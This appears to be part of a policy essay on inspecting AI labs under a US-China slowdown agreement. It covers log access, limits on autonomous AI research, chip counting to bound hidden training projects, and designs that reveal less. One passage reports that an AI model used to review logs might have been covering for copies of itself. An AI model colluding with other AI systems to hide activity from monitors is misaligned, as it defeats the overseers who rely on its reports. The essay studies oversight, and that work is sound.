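Inspectors would walk around offices and data centers, question employees, and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. They would see roughly what a company's head of information security sees. None of OpenAI's four outside assessors can see as much, because none can read its Slack.

Inspectors from other governments would mainly enforce a ban on AI systems doing AI research unsupervised. They would first check whether the jobs using the most computing were research into stronger models. They could also cap how long agents work alone, track how much computing a company uses to run its own models, and make sure that no AI system starts a training run or approves a release.

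A second limit would cover training done after a model's initial training. Inspectors would measure how much more capable the model had become. If the gain was too large, they would block the model's release or the training environments responsible. Labs could still train models to resist attacks or for narrow uses such as medicine.

Inspectors can tell from a job log whether a person or an agent started a run. Deciding whether the run counts as forbidden research is harder, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Within one country, a regulator or a court can settle disputes over this, but two rival governments would have to negotiate each one.

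### Records and interviews under a hostile government

Choussat and Khoja first argue that the records already exist. They say most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes, to produce training data and help with automation, and save logs of their experiments. Giving inspectors access would then mostly mean changing permissions.

The Hugging Face investigation suggests that foreign inspectors would struggle to get complete records. Although OpenAI was cooperating, its second collection of transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. A company whose government had told it to hide a project could hand over much less, and a foreign inspector would have no court to punish it for false records.

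Interviews also become less useful. A domestic regulator can protect an engineer who reports their employer. But an engineer in Shenzhen who told an American inspector about a hidden training run would be exposing their own government, which might call it spying. An American who described a classified project to a Chinese inspector would face the same risk. Inspectors could still ask several people the same question and compare the answers, as bank examiners do, but they should expect few people to confide in them.

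To read the logs, inspectors would use the company's own AI agents or "trusted external AIs." METR's investigators could not rule out that OpenAI's model was covering for copies of itself, and in an international inspection the host would also have a reason to tamper with the company's model. The host would also object to the visiting side's model, since an American model reading every message at a Chinese lab would be well suited to espionage. The two sides might accept a model with published weights, running on computers that both have examined, though it would probably miss more.

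### What inspectors could carry home

Skeptics of a slowdown argue that governments would refuse any monitoring that might leak trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets leak anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on Slack. A foreign state can bribe or threaten insiders, hack the network, or plant spyware in hardware before it reaches the lab. Choussat and Khoja conclude that if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up using stolen methods.

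This argument is probably right about individual secrets, but less convincing about the total. An inspector could read the whole history of a method, including the failed attempts, and ask the engineer why it worked, while a spy gets whatever is within reach and may not understand it. AI companies also still act as if they have secrets to protect. Anthropic, for example, withholds its model architecture even from METR.

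The governments don't seem to accept leaks either. Asia Times (2026) reported that protecting intellectual property would top the agenda of the leaders' September summit, alongside AI risk. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

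American inspectors in Chinese labs could learn efficient engineering methods, and Chinese inspectors in American labs could learn how American companies train their strongest models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that Chinese developers have made up for scarce chips with better engineering. Many of their models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token, and DeepSeek has developed a form of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, that needs less computation. American companies could apply such methods with far more chips.

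This exchange might calm both sides while the agreement held, because neither would have to fear that the other was far ahead in methods. If the agreement collapsed, both would resume the race with each other's best ideas. Better methods also make cheating easier during the agreement, because a method that halves the computing needed for a given result doubles what a hidden project can do with its chips.

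### Bounding hidden projects by counting chips

Inspectors in declared labs would not see undeclared ones. Choussat and Khoja propose finding undeclared labs by counting chips. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, and the factories that make them are hard to hide. The two governments would require chip producers to hand over production and sales records, then compare the total with the computing power that declared projects use. They would also check satellite images and electricity use.

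How much this rules out depends on how accurate the count is. Suppose a country has three million advanced chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second at 35% efficiency. The table shows how long the uncounted chips would take to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Share the count misses | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150,000 | 22 days |
| 1% | 30,000 | 110 days |
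| 0.1% | 3,000 | About 3 years |

A count that is off by 5% would let a cheater do a frontier training run every month. With a 1% error, a cheater could do about three a year, which is slow by current standards but might be enough to win a race in which everyone else had stopped.

Reducing the error to 1% would be difficult. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a US investigation into possible chip smuggling by an industry executive, and smuggled chips would appear in the sales records under the wrong buyer. Owners could also report working chips as broken. China is buying few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy. Bessent says this is because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. As that supply grows, the count will depend more on Chinese factory records, and the United States would want inspectors at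 the factories too.

The count also does not cover work that needs few chips. Researchers not on any inspector's list could develop a new training method at home or at a university, test it on small models, and bring it to the lab after the agreement ended. Whole-lab inspection would therefore limit large training runs better than it would limit research, although Choussat and Khoja most want to slow automated research.

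### Whether governments would open their own projects

Governments' own sites would be the hardest to inspect. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argued that classified sites would stay closed to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. The commenter also doubted that counting chips could distinguish research from routine use of finished models.

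The reply defending the essay was that inspectors need to know only where the large groups of chips are, not what runs on them. If a government refuses to open such a site, its rival can treat the refusal as grounds for sabotage. The reply compared this to nuclear enrichment plants, where a country that turns away inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency faces pressure from other states, up to the destruction of the plant.

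The nuclear comparison weakens the case for the proposal. The United States and China, the two countries that would have to accept whole-lab inspection, are among the few that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, and it does not oblige them to open their military programs to the International Atomic Energy Agency. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in 2025, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking an American or Chinese data center would be far more dangerous, so a threat to do so would be less believable.

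Choussat and Khoja suggest milder measures for a country that refuses or withdraws access, including export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks that corrupt training data. These might slow a rival, but a government attacked this way would be unlikely to let the attacker's inspectors stay in its labs.

A partial agreement might still be worth having. Each side could exempt a declared number of chips for secret government work, and inspectors would check that its other chips stayed within the rules. Under the assumptions above, 3,000 exempt chips would need about three years to train a frontier model, but military and intelligence agencies would probably ask for many more chips.

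### Why distrust favors data centers over offices

Cold War inspectors had an easier task than inspectors inside AI labs would. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, according to Uppsala University (2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Choussat and Khoja cite later inspections, in which Russians and Americans counted warheads at each other's bases.

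In both cases the inspectors were looking for objects they could count, which they could do without learning how to build them. An AI model can be sent out of a lab over a network, so a guard at the gate would not detect it. Whole-lab inspection addresses this by placing inspectors where the models are designed.

Being there in person matters more for a foreign inspector than for a domestic one. A US agency can review an American company's records remotely because lying to the agency is a crime. An American inspector in China would have no such protection and would learn more from choosing a chip at random, reading its serial number and following its cables than from the company's records. Living in the country also makes surprise visits possible, whereas an inspector who had to apply for a visa could arrive after an eleven-day training run had finished.

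These advantages are mostly at data centers and chip factories, where an inspector learns little about how a company trains its models. In the lab's offices, the inspector would mainly read records the host had prepared, while sitting where the most valuable secrets are. Staff are also much less likely to mention something unrecorded to a foreign official than to a domestic one, so a desk in the office would be less useful to a foreign inspector and riskier for the host.

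### Designs that reveal less

Governments could limit what inspectors take home in several ways, and could combine them.

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams | An inspector from each country works with a partner from the other, so the host knows everything the visitor saw | Staff won't speak freely |
| Viewing room | Inspectors read logs on a computer inside the lab, without phones, copies or a network connection | They still remember what they read |
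| International staff | Inspectors from other countries report to an international agency, which tells governments only about breaches | Spies would target the agency, and few such experts exist outside the two countries |
| Yes-or-no answers | Software that both sides have examined runs an agreed check and reports only the result | It answers only the questions that somebody thought to ask |

Since the early 1990s, a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil has sent inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear facilities. The two countries had stopped competing to build nuclear weapons by then, whereas the United States and China are still competing over AI.

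International staff would suit Beijing better than Washington. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. President Trump said at the November summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI).

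Yes-or-no answers protect secrets best, but only if the questions are fixed in advance. One answer reveals very little, but twenty can pick out one possibility from about a million, so an inspector who chose each question after hearing the last answer could gradually work out a training method. The fixed questions might include whether any job had passed 10^26 operations, or whether a person had approved every large run.

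Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues for relying on technology so that the two countries can slow down "without having to naively trust one another." Choussat and Khoja consider such tools useful but not necessary, and would develop them during the time gained through inspection. Inspectors could begin at data centers, and software could be used to answer questions about the labs as it became trustworthy.

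### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The U.S. and Chinese governments have not mentioned inspection in anything they have announced. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials from the two countries held talks on AI in September. At the summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the talks and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next round would take place by November.

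The announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Bessent said in a November speech that the governments also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. They could do this without either side showing the other a model.

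Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

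Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that even an incident channel would require both governments to first make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on, probably with dedicated technical staff. The United States has no such federal requirement yet, so no American official had a duty to make OpenAI tell even Australia, a friendly government, about the Medicare intrusion sooner.
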